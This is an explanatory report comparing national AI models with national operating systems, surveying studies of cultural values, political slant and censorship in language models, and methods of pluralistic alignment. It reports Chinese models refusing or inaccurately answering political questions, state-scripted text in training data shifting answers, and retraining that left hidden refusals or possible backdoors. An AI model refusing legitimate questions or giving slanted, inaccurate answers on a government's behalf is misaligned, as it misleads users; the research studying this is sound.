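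Chance explains only part of the difference between small groups, because random samples of a community resembled the full community more closely than its demographic groups did. The choice of countries matters more, because China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage. Comparing South Korea with Nigeria would very likely produce a larger gap between cultures.

National differences are still detectable. *PLURAL* trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a person came from, using only their survey answers, and it was right 89% of the time, against 20% by chance. The two results are compatible because a program that combines dozens of answers can add up many small differences into a confident guess. A person's country is still a poor guide to their view on a single issue such as divorce.

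Yao and colleagues found that even a person's own questionnaire ranking of the ten values was a poor guide to how that person ranked values in a concrete situation. They checked, for example, whether a participant who put conformity above self-direction on the questionnaire also did so when a colleague wanted to report the boss. The questionnaire predicted the order correctly in about 53% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the weakness may come from the method, since a language model had to translate the values that people named into the questionnaire's ten categories. But participants' priorities also shifted with the subject in a sensible way. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and justice, but about a third as much as self-direction on choices about their own lives.

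This is a problem for a model tuned to survey averages. It might learn how much Koreans value conformity on average, then assume they value it equally when filing a tax return and when choosing a husband. People from the same culture ranked values most similarly when the topic was also the same, so local judgments about particular kinds of situation look like a better target than a general profile.

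The comparisons used in ordinary preference training would not reliably collect those judgments. Yao and colleagues used an existing dataset to examine the reasons people gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11% mentioned agreement with the values expressed, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Even if a ministry hired thousands of local raters, their comparisons could mainly show which answers they found useful.

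A test of a regional model against its own population also has to specify whether people should report their own views or those they consider typical of their community. Re3Culture asked participants to answer once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects, and the two sets of answers differed. When language models imitated these communities, their answers were closer to the expectations than to people's own views, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. The judges in the *PLURAL* study also rated what was typical of their country, not what they agreed with. A model can therefore satisfy such judges by reproducing what citizens believe is typical of their country, whether or not they agree with it.

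"National values" can mean an average, a spread of opinion or a set of expectations, and each would produce a different model. An Indian model that always gave the most common view would recommend military rule to everyone, including the 28% who think it is a bad idea. A model that gave each view as often as Indians hold it would recommend military rule to some users and advise others against it. The survey provides the percentages needed for either design, but someone in India would still have to choose between them.

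## Studies of how models treat political subjects

Most of the tests described so far concern private life, such as divorce, religion and table manners. A model's origin affects its answers more when the subject is a state, a leader or a protest, and some governments have made rules about those answers.

### Descriptions of 3,991 public figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured models' political leanings without asking for their opinions. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The paper's example begins "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the man who leaked American surveillance secrets. In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and rated what the writer probably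 thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude rated its description of Snowden 0.5, or neutral.

GPT-4 labelled each person with political causes, based on their Wikipedia summary. The 61 labels included support for the European Union and opposition to it. For each combination of model and language, the researchers averaged the scores of everyone with a given label. They then subtracted the overall averages to show whom a model favours compared with other models, without assuming that any position is neutral.

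In English, French and Spanish, the models rated people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism relatively highly. In Chinese they favoured China's supporters over its critics, and in Russian they were more critical of the West. Grouping the models by region gave similar results. Western models favoured human rights and minority causes, Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with nationalisation and Marxism, and Chinese models rated China's critics particularly low. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and gave relatively low scores to people associated with peace, equality and human rights.

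Some of the regional difference is a difference between languages. Suppose every model scores human rights activists 0.7 in English, French and Spanish and 0.5 in Arabic. An Emirati model tested in Arabic and English would average 0.6, while an American model tested in English, French and Spanish would average 0.7, even though the maker's location made no difference. The models in the study did support different sets of languages. The study's most striking list has the same problem, since it compares Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models gave much higher scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

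Comparisons within one country and language avoid this problem and also showed clear differences. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's leaned towards central planning, China and Russia, whereas Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to disadvantaged groups, the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

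Each model graded its own descriptions, so a low score may reflect a harsh description or harsh grading. The study also could not identify what caused the differences, because most developers publish too little about how they train their models.

### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the cause by testing pairs of small models released by seven developers. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and the chat model made from it, so any new preference in the chat model must have appeared after pretraining.

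The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and each side blames the other. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' positions and roles, so a model that always picks the first name would choose each country equally often. They based the main results on the 31 scenarios in which the models usually named different countries for the two questions, as they would if they had a real preference.

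The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

score = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. In English, the Chinese models scored as follows:

| Model | Developer | Pretrained version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
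| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. If the direction of each shift were decided by a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. Two of the six are also doubtful cases, because GLM's "pretrained" version behaved as if it had already had some post-training and Mistral's gave almost no probability to either permitted answer.

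Qwen is much stronger evidence. Its pretrained version was close to neutral, but its chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. On average, the preference was as strong for routine incidents, such as border and trade disputes, as for politically charged ones, although sovereignty disputes scored highest. The preference for China was strongest against Japan and the United States. Qwen also favoured the invented country "Zhaodong" and disfavoured the invented country "Bretherland". Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced the preference by about half on one form of the question and a third on the other. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found that such simple instructions did little to stop models from favouring particular national accounts of disputed historical events.

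But when Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasons first, it picked China about as often as the other country, though the underlying probabilities still leaned slightly towards China. Chatbots normally give reasons when asked about a border incident, so the 18 to 1 figure overstates what users would notice.

Bladon and Bent found Qwen the most pro-Chinese of four Chinese models, while Buyl and colleagues found it relatively friendly to the West. Buyl and colleagues compared Qwen with different models, including Baidu's, and tested a version about ten times larger. They also made the comparison in Chinese, in which the smaller Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +1.92. Both findings could be right, since a model can be more Western-leaning than Baidu's and still side with China against Japan.

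### State media in the training text

The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* claims more than the experiment can establish. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a pretrained model may have a preference that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. There is also direct evidence that pretraining text affects models' political answers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large open collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with such articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

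The researchers then gave an American model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on scripted Chinese news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocracy. It still did so after training on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages, but after the same number of scripted articles it called China a democracy.

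Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about Chinese politics after the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. Beijing's regulators have no authority over OpenAI, but their control of the Chinese press seems to have affected its model.

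These findings are compatible with Qwen's shift. All seven pretrained models in Bladon and Bent's study leaned more towards China in Chinese than in English, five of them by less than 0.35. Pretraining text may therefore give a model a mild, language-dependent lean that post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse.

### Recipes in the enemy's language

A model's responses may also contain political assumptions when the user hasn't asked about politics. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of the user's "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The requests came in 17 languages, and the recipe was either for a national dish or for plain pancakes. A model could respond with a question about which language the user meant, a refusal, or a guess.

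Many guesses were the same regardless of where the model was made. All eight models translated into Russian for speakers of Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and into Arabic for speakers of Hebrew. No model defaulted to its maker's language. The four Chinese models closely resembled each other. They and Google's Gemini guessed about equally often, while Claude and GPT-5 asked for clarification more often. When GPT-5 did guess, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to the other American models'.

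The study collected 15,680 responses, but it repeated each request ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the number of distinct cases is closer to 1,568. Gorovaia and colleagues call their work exploratory and warn against inferring intentions from it. A model that picks Russian for a Ukrainian speaker may simply be inferring whom the user means. The similarity among the Chinese models could have come from shared training data, and it did not reflect a Chinese worldview.

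### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, or harms the nation's image. The Communist Party's official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony, equality and freedom. Most people anywhere would endorse several of them, so a developer can learn much more about what to change from the prohibitions than from the list.

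The government leaves most of the enforcement to companies, as it does with social media. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to the public. The regulator registered 238 services in 2024. It also audits models, and according to research by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the audits focus on whether a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

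These methods affect several of the stages at which a model acquires values. The rules cover the training data and require developers to retrain models that produce illegal content, and the campaign also led to stronger filters. None of the checks that Pan and Xu describe compares a model's answers with Chinese public opinion.

### What refusal studies measure

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

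| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 0–3% |

The researchers also checked the length and accuracy of the models' answers, which refusal rates don't measure. The Chinese models' answers were shorter on average, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. Some responses questioned whether a dissident really was one, and others described internet censorship as lawful management without mentioning what it blocks. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Any single mistake like this may be an ordinary error, since the non-Chinese models also made some.

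Several comparisons point to government rules as a cause. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on the thirty questions about subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. If the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious, they should have refused those questions too. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed the refusal rates less than the model's origin did, so Chinese training text alone can't explain the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

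Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models they tested date from 2023. They also queried the models through APIs, and people using the public apps may face further controls. In manual tests, they saw censorship that affected whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers.

### Ideological neutrality in American procurement

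The United States has a narrower rule, which applies to companies that want to sell AI to the government. Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) describes President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government", which requires these companies to ensure that their AI is "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example of a biased ideology. The article finds this contradictory, because the government is demanding unbiased models while dictating how they should treat a disputed subject.

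The American order sets conditions for government purchases, so a company that ignores it loses the government as a customer but can keep selling to everyone else. In China, a public chatbot that fails its assessment can't legally launch. The American order could still affect ordinary users if companies find it easier to train one model for everybody, though writing a separate system prompt for government customers would take little work.

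Enforcing neutrality also requires someone to define it. Buyl and colleagues consider neutrality a culturally defined idea and warn that rules imposing it are open to political abuse. An official could learn from their data that Gemini is warmer than Grok towards people associated with progressive causes, but not which of the two is neutral. They collected the data before the order, so the results can't show whether the order changed anything.

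### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so outsiders could try to change its political behaviour. North Korea's Red Star OS, by contrast, restarts the computer when a user alters its protected files.

The American search company Perplexity did this within weeks. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, wrote 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model on them. It named the new model R1-1776, after the year of American independence, and reported that it answered freely and reasoned as well as before. Microsoft made another version by training R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where it was reportedly biased, plus 110,000 examples on safety and refusals. According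 to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, the new version answers most of the questions that R1 had refused.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independently tested the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. They found political censorship on ten groups of topics in a compressed copy, but the full-precision model refused none of them. Compression saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. It usually changes a model's behaviour very little, but here it brought back refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers, and it fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

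A company with modest resources can change the political defaults set by a model's maker, at least on the subjects it thinks to include. The return of the refusals suggests that the retraining masked DeepSeek's training without completely removing it. Retraining on a list of 300 topics also might not change a general preference like Qwen's, which appeared in disputes between invented countries. R1-1776 replaced a Chinese company's choices about Tiananmen with an American company's. Most historians would probably prefer the American company's choices, but a government that adopted the model would still be relying on foreign judgment.

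The same tests provide unusually clear evidence that a model can pick up political defaults, in this case Chinese censorship, from training on another model's answers. DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta, on answers from the full R1 to make its own 70-billion-parameter version. Rager and colleagues found that Llama discussed all the groups of politically sensitive Chinese topics on their list, while DeepSeek's version refused to discuss them.

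### A government's values and its people's

DeepSeek refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's political questions, yet on the moral questionnaires that Haslett and colleagues used, a DeepSeek model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. These results are compatible because the studies asked about different things. China's audits concentrate on political questions, and a developer can pass them by training on those questions and filtering the rest. This doesn't require changing what the model tells a couple about divorce. Qwen's preference for China in routine incidents suggests that a model's political slant can extend well beyond a list of banned subjects, but that preference still concerns states rather than personal morality.

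The people whom American models described more warmly than Chinese models did were mostly Chinese. They included activists who had spent their lives arguing about how China should be governed, and Hong Kong politicians with many local voters. A model that refuses to discuss them follows the government's position in a disagreement among Chinese people, so it would be a mistake to call the political part "Chinese values". On private morality, where researchers do have survey data, the Chinese models' answers were far from those of the Chinese public.

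A developer who wanted to represent the public's political views would have trouble finding them. Survey respondents may hesitate to criticise their government, and censors have removed much of the critical writing from the Chinese web, where much of the remaining political writing comes from state-scripted articles. Other countries have this problem too. Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models about 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in its own language rather than in English. In a country with little press freedom, training a national model on more local text would probably move it towards the government's views, even if its developers only wanted it to sound like the people.

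## How far the comparison holds, and what it implies for pluralism

A government's views can enter a national AI model through the newspapers it is trained on, but they can't enter an operating system this way because it isn't trained on text. On other points, such as reliance on foreign developers, the two kinds of campaign look much alike.

| Mechanism | Operating systems | AI models | Does it carry over? |
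|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a foreign foundation | Kylin and Astra Linux use the international Linux kernel | Many national models start from Llama or Qwen | Yes, and models are harder to inspect |
| Pull of the better product | Windows had the programs | American and Chinese developers have the money | Yes, for a different reason |
| Mandates that reach offices but not the public | Chinese state bodies switched while most other PCs kept Windows | A ministry can choose its staff's chatbot but not the public's | Probably |
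| Sanctions as a spur | Huawei wrote HarmonyOS after losing Google's services | France promised its AI industry more money after a US cut-off | Partly |
| Program compatibility | Windows programs need porting to Linux | Most models accept the same plain-language request | No |
| Dependence on updates | Unrepaired faults expose a system to attack | Downloaded weights keep working but age | Only in part |
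| Moral content | Hardly any | Judgments on family, religion and politics | No |

### Where the older record applies

A foreign foundation is harder to inspect in a model than in an operating system. The Linux kernel's code is open to anyone, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on search software built from fully open models, points out that developers who release a model's weights often withhold the pretraining text and much of the later training process. Further training can correct a known fault, such as a Chinese model's denial of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but a model that then passes its tests may still have other unwanted behaviours or hidden backdoors. For example, DeepSeek's refusals returned when Perplexity's retrained version of the model was compressed.

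The appeal of the better product was obvious in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Within days, President Macron was discussing with AI executives and other G7 leaders how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*. Both governments wanted more secure access to the same product, which makes little sense if their main complaint was the models' American values.

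The pull has a different cause, though. Windows was more useful largely because other companies wrote programs for it, whereas the leading models are better mainly because their makers spend more on them and can spread the cost over customers worldwide. A government could therefore catch up by spending, without persuading everyone else to switch, but few can afford it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that nobody besides the United States and China can match the resources required.

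A mandate to use national chatbots would probably change only what people use in the office, as mandates to replace Windows did, unless the state also controls the network. According to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank Brookings, China's Great Firewall helped drive out Google and Yahoo. A firewall can block a foreign chatbot that runs on servers abroad, but it couldn't stop people from installing pirated copies of Windows from discs. It also can't remove a model that somebody has already downloaded.

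The June cut-off also gave governments a reason to build their own models. The American order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, which forced Anthropic to suspend the two models for all its customers, as Chan (2026) explains in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) called the episode "yet another boost" for Europe's technological sovereignty agenda. But the pressure was much weaker than what Huawei faced. Huawei had phones to sell and lost Google's services for years, whereas Anthropic's customers could use other models until the suspended ones returned after 19 days.

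### Where the older record misleads

People can switch between models far more easily than between operating systems. Someone can ask a national model about a tax form and an American one about a spreadsheet without porting anything. Companies mix models too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that sophisticated users of any infrastructure avoid relying on a single supplier, and gives the example of Microsoft, which built Meta's Llama into its products and developed its own Phi models.

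In the earlier worked example, the network effect b was 10 points. Suppose it is 0.5 for chatbots. A national model with 10% of users then needs a quality lead of just over 0.4 points, instead of 8, to win people from a foreign model with 90%. But a temporary mandate can no longer give a mediocre model a lasting advantage. Even a 100% share now offsets a quality gap of only half a point, so users of a national model that is 2 points worse would leave when the mandate ended.

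AI still has lock-in, but much of it comes from the infrastructure and software around the model. Tanner and colleagues point to cloud providers, whose integrated tools make leaving expensive, and to software that works best with one company's chips. A ministry could replace its model in a week and still depend on the same American data centre.

Updates matter less for a model than for an operating system, and some users would rather not have them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied an online forum for people who run open models on their own machines. These users valued working offline and avoiding silent updates that change a model's behaviour, even though the open models often performed worse than proprietary ones. Countries that wait for the next release may also not get the developer's best model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that developers often publish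 the weights of an older or smaller model than their leading one, or publish them late.

A fixed copy has a clear advantage for values because nobody abroad can retune it. It also lets researchers repeat earlier tests. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the original version of GPT-3 that it studied is no longer available, so nobody can repeat its tests. The drawback is that opinions change, so a model frozen in 2026 would still give 2026's advice on marriage in 2040.

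The largest difference between operating systems and AI models is that a model always has moral content, whether its owner chose it or inherited it. The history of national operating systems is therefore useful evidence about who will control national models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether those models will add to the range of values available.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve or represent many value perspectives instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. To see how they differ, suppose a user writes: "My mother is 82 and can't live alone any more. Should she move in with us or go into a care home?"

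An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Here the reply might cover moving her in, paying for help in her own home, sharing the care with siblings, and a care home. If the developer wrongly counts a fringe view as reasonable, the model will present it as one side of a balanced debate.

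A steerable model follows a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a single value. If the user adds that her mother's independence matters most, the model should base its advice on that. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also lead to stereotyping, since not every Korean daughter wants advice based on Confucian duty.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does:

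probability that the model gives an answer ≈ share of the population that gives it

If 50% of people would move the mother in, 30% would hire help and 20% would choose a care home, then 100 separate requests should produce those answers roughly 50, 30 and 20 times. This is useful for predicting a survey, but it is an odd way to advise a family, because the answer a family gets depends on luck.

Any of these claims also needs a stated population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how a national match can hide errors. Its example, adapted here to care, is a country with equal numbers of rural and urban people, where 80% of rural people and 20% of urban people would move the mother in. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the national total of 50% right but badly misrepresents both groups.

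Wu and Bodhwani also surveyed work published up to October 2026. Among the 29 papers that met their stricter criteria, they found seven tests of steering by country and ten of matching countries' distributions, but none of whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country. For a question that divides families, whether it covers that range is probably the most useful thing to know about a national model.

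### What post-training does to the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary post-training can reduce distributional pluralism. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after post-training. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germans. The Japanese and American publics were 0.26 apart, so the post-trained model was about twice as far from either public as they were from each other.

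Gemma's distance grew by similar amounts for all three countries, so a move towards American opinion can't explain the increase. When people disagree on a question, post-trained models tend to concentrate on a few of the answers. A country that adapts such a model may therefore need to restore the range of answers as well as change the average answer.

Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, dispute the idea that post-training simply removes diversity. They attribute most of the apparent loss to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content, and to longer answers that combine several of the replies a pretrained model might have given separately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports the view that ordinary chatbot replies already tend to offer a few perspectives because they are long. A model can appear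 to lack diversity on a multiple-choice test, which makes it pick one option, and still discuss three of the options when someone asks about a parent.

### Four routes, one question

Suppose two countries have equal populations. In one, 70% of people think that an ageing parent should move in with the family, and in the other 30% do. A single global model that always recommends moving in matches the view of half of all users. Two national models that each give their own country's majority answer match the view of 70%. That is a gain, but 30% of people in each country get an answer they disagree with from their national model.

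If the national models instead gave each view as often as their citizens hold it, they would agree with a random user only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that explained both views would cover everyone's view in both countries and wouldn't have to be national. A local developer may still explain the options better, because it knows what care homes cost and what the law requires of children. The gain in values may also be smaller than calculated, since the country versions in *PLURAL* were very similar.

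**Open weights adapted by many groups.** A carers' charity, a mosque and a nurses' union could each adapt the same open model without government permission, and could do so across national borders. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method by Feng and others, connects a base model to several such community models. In the Overton version, another model merges their contributions into one reply, so the daughter would read the mosque's view alongside the nurses' view.

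The merging model can lose or soften a view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids merging by training a single small model to give several perspectives itself. Matching a population raises a deeper problem, because the developer weights each community model by its group's size, for example the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The community models may also all share traits inherited from the original base model.

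**Global models that adjust to the user.** One model could serve everyone by adapting during the conversation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adjusts a model to a group's preferences at the time of use, based on a few examples. This avoids much of the cost of maintaining separate models. The daughter could get advice suited to her own priorities wherever she lives.

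This works best if she states those priorities herself. In the Re3Culture data, people's general values barely predicted how they ranked values in a concrete situation, so a profile built from her nationality or an old questionnaire would be a poor substitute. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting one user's preference does not show that a model represents disagreement in a population. If the model tells all users what they already think, the daughter may never learn why her brother disagrees. The company also decides how far the model will adapt to a user, and it can change that decision later.

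**Public participation.** Citizens could help to set the principles by which developers judge a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues describe a jury whose members each rate possible answers, and a "welfare function" that combines the ratings. One family of such functions is:

score = (average of rating^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest rating matters. Suppose ten jurors rate two replies to the daughter. Six give "move her in" a 9 and four give it a 1. All ten give a 5 to the other reply, which sets out the choices and suggests asking her mother first. With α at 0, "move her in" wins 5.8 to 5. With α at 2, it loses 2.1 to 5. The ratings are the same in both cases, so whoever sets α here decides which reply wins.

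Something similar already works on a smaller scale. DeepMind trained a model to write consensus statements that participants preferred to those written by individual people, and Twitter's Community Notes relied on agreement between users who often disagreed. But juries need a lot of data, people may not use the rating scale in the same way, and some philosophers deny that values can be traded off in a sum. The timing of public input also matters. The Swiss residents surveyed for Apertus approved principles that the project had already drafted, so they had much less influence than if they had written the principles themselves.

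Participation can be combined with any of the other routes, because it concerns who decides a model's principles, not where the model comes from. A panel of French citizens could write the principles for an American model, and a ministry could write the principles for a national model without consulting the public.

### The dispute over control

Most arguments for national models concern control. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, calls AI sovereignty "politically potent but analytically ambiguous" and traces it to a wish to manage dependence and to obtain AI suited to local contexts. Only the wish for locally suited AI concerns values, and only partly. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) lists cultural and linguistic representation as just one of six motives, alongside others such as national security and economic competitiveness.

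The strongest argument is about authority. Macron told the AI Impact Summit in India that no country should be only a market where foreign companies sell models and collect citizens' data. Tanner and colleagues accept that sovereignty policies can restore democratic control over decisions that distant, unaccountable people would otherwise make. A government can also exercise authority by regulating foreign products, as the EU does with its data protection law, which covers the models people actually use. But no law can make a foreign supplier stay or prevent the supplier's home government from ordering it to leave.

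One reason to build a national model is to have a fallback. At the G7 summit, Macron promised more funding for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, which Newsday (2026) described as an insurance policy. A downloaded open model is a cheaper fallback, but US restrictions could limit its use. In July 2026, concern that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted a letter to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that if Washington decides which foreign open models its allies may use, both the closed and the open models available to a dependent country could fall under American jurisdiction. A model trained at home would help in that case, if someone had kept it good enough to use.

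Some governments also hope for bargaining power, including a greater say in international AI rules. A domestic model may help them look like producers instead of customers, but assets that don't depend on having one seem more useful in negotiations. Chatham House points to the Gulf states' cheap energy and to the cool climates of Sweden, Canada and Finland, which reduce the power data centres need. The Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips.

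Skills are the least disputed benefit. *Thomson* ties sovereignty to the ability to change a model deeply, and even Wayan Vota, a critic of national models, wants poorer countries to learn to adapt and deploy AI. The two differ on how much model-building this takes. A team that adapts an open model learns a great deal, but not how to pretrain one.

Vota (2025), in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, argues against sovereign models on grounds of cost. GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train, and four American companies spent more than $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2024. Europe's roughly $2 billion supercomputing project is 2% of that. Vota estimates that perhaps 10% of uses need sovereign control and says global models are better for the rest. At an event reported by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, Sierra Leone's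 chief minister, David Sengeh, similarly said that his country need not invest billions in its own model.

These comparisons count most against a government that wants to match the leading American models. Singapore launched SEA-LION with about $52 million to support Southeast Asian languages and public services, not to compete at the frontier. Vota's 10% is also an estimate that isn't based on a count. The main success Vota cites is a telemedicine service that halved the time to diagnosis, but a good diagnosis varies much less between countries than good advice about a parent does.

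Both sides include people with commercial interests. Dale calls the Nvidia chief's criticism of Britain's lack of infrastructure "somewhat self-serving", since Britain would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings. In a Brookings report, Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer of AI and recommend "managed interdependence" instead. Tony Blair Institute researchers reach a similar conclusion and warn that seeking complete control can weaken a country.

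### The dispute over value diversity

Two Asian projects make the clearest claims about values. Singapore's SEA-LION aims partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan developed TAIDE partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that must follow "core socialist values", according to Tanner and colleagues. The Taiwanese claim has better evidence. Chinese models differ most from others on Chinese politics, and Taiwanese users could easily start using a mainland model because Taiwan and the mainland share a written language, though they use different forms of its characters. Singapore has less reason to be confident that regional training will remove an American outlook on family and religion, given the tests of Indian models.

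Critics say that many national models are foreign models with new names. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, answers this criticism in a foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report, where he explains that Ukraine chose Google's Gemma for its sovereign model because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". Chae and colleagues also count models derived from Llama 3 as sovereign if developers fine-tuned them on carefully chosen local data. *Thomson* makes the strongest claim, arguing that after a few rounds of further training it hardly matters which open model a developer started from.

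Bornyakov's answer is mostly right about control, since Google can't take back the weights, but whether it holds for values needs testing each time. Owning the adaptation layer lets Ukraine change what Gemma's developers taught it about family duty, but doesn't show that anybody has done so. *Thomson*'s argument could be true of a model after years of heavy retraining. But one round of retraining can leave a model further from its own public, as happened with Sarvam-M, which leaned further towards American opinion than the French model it came from.

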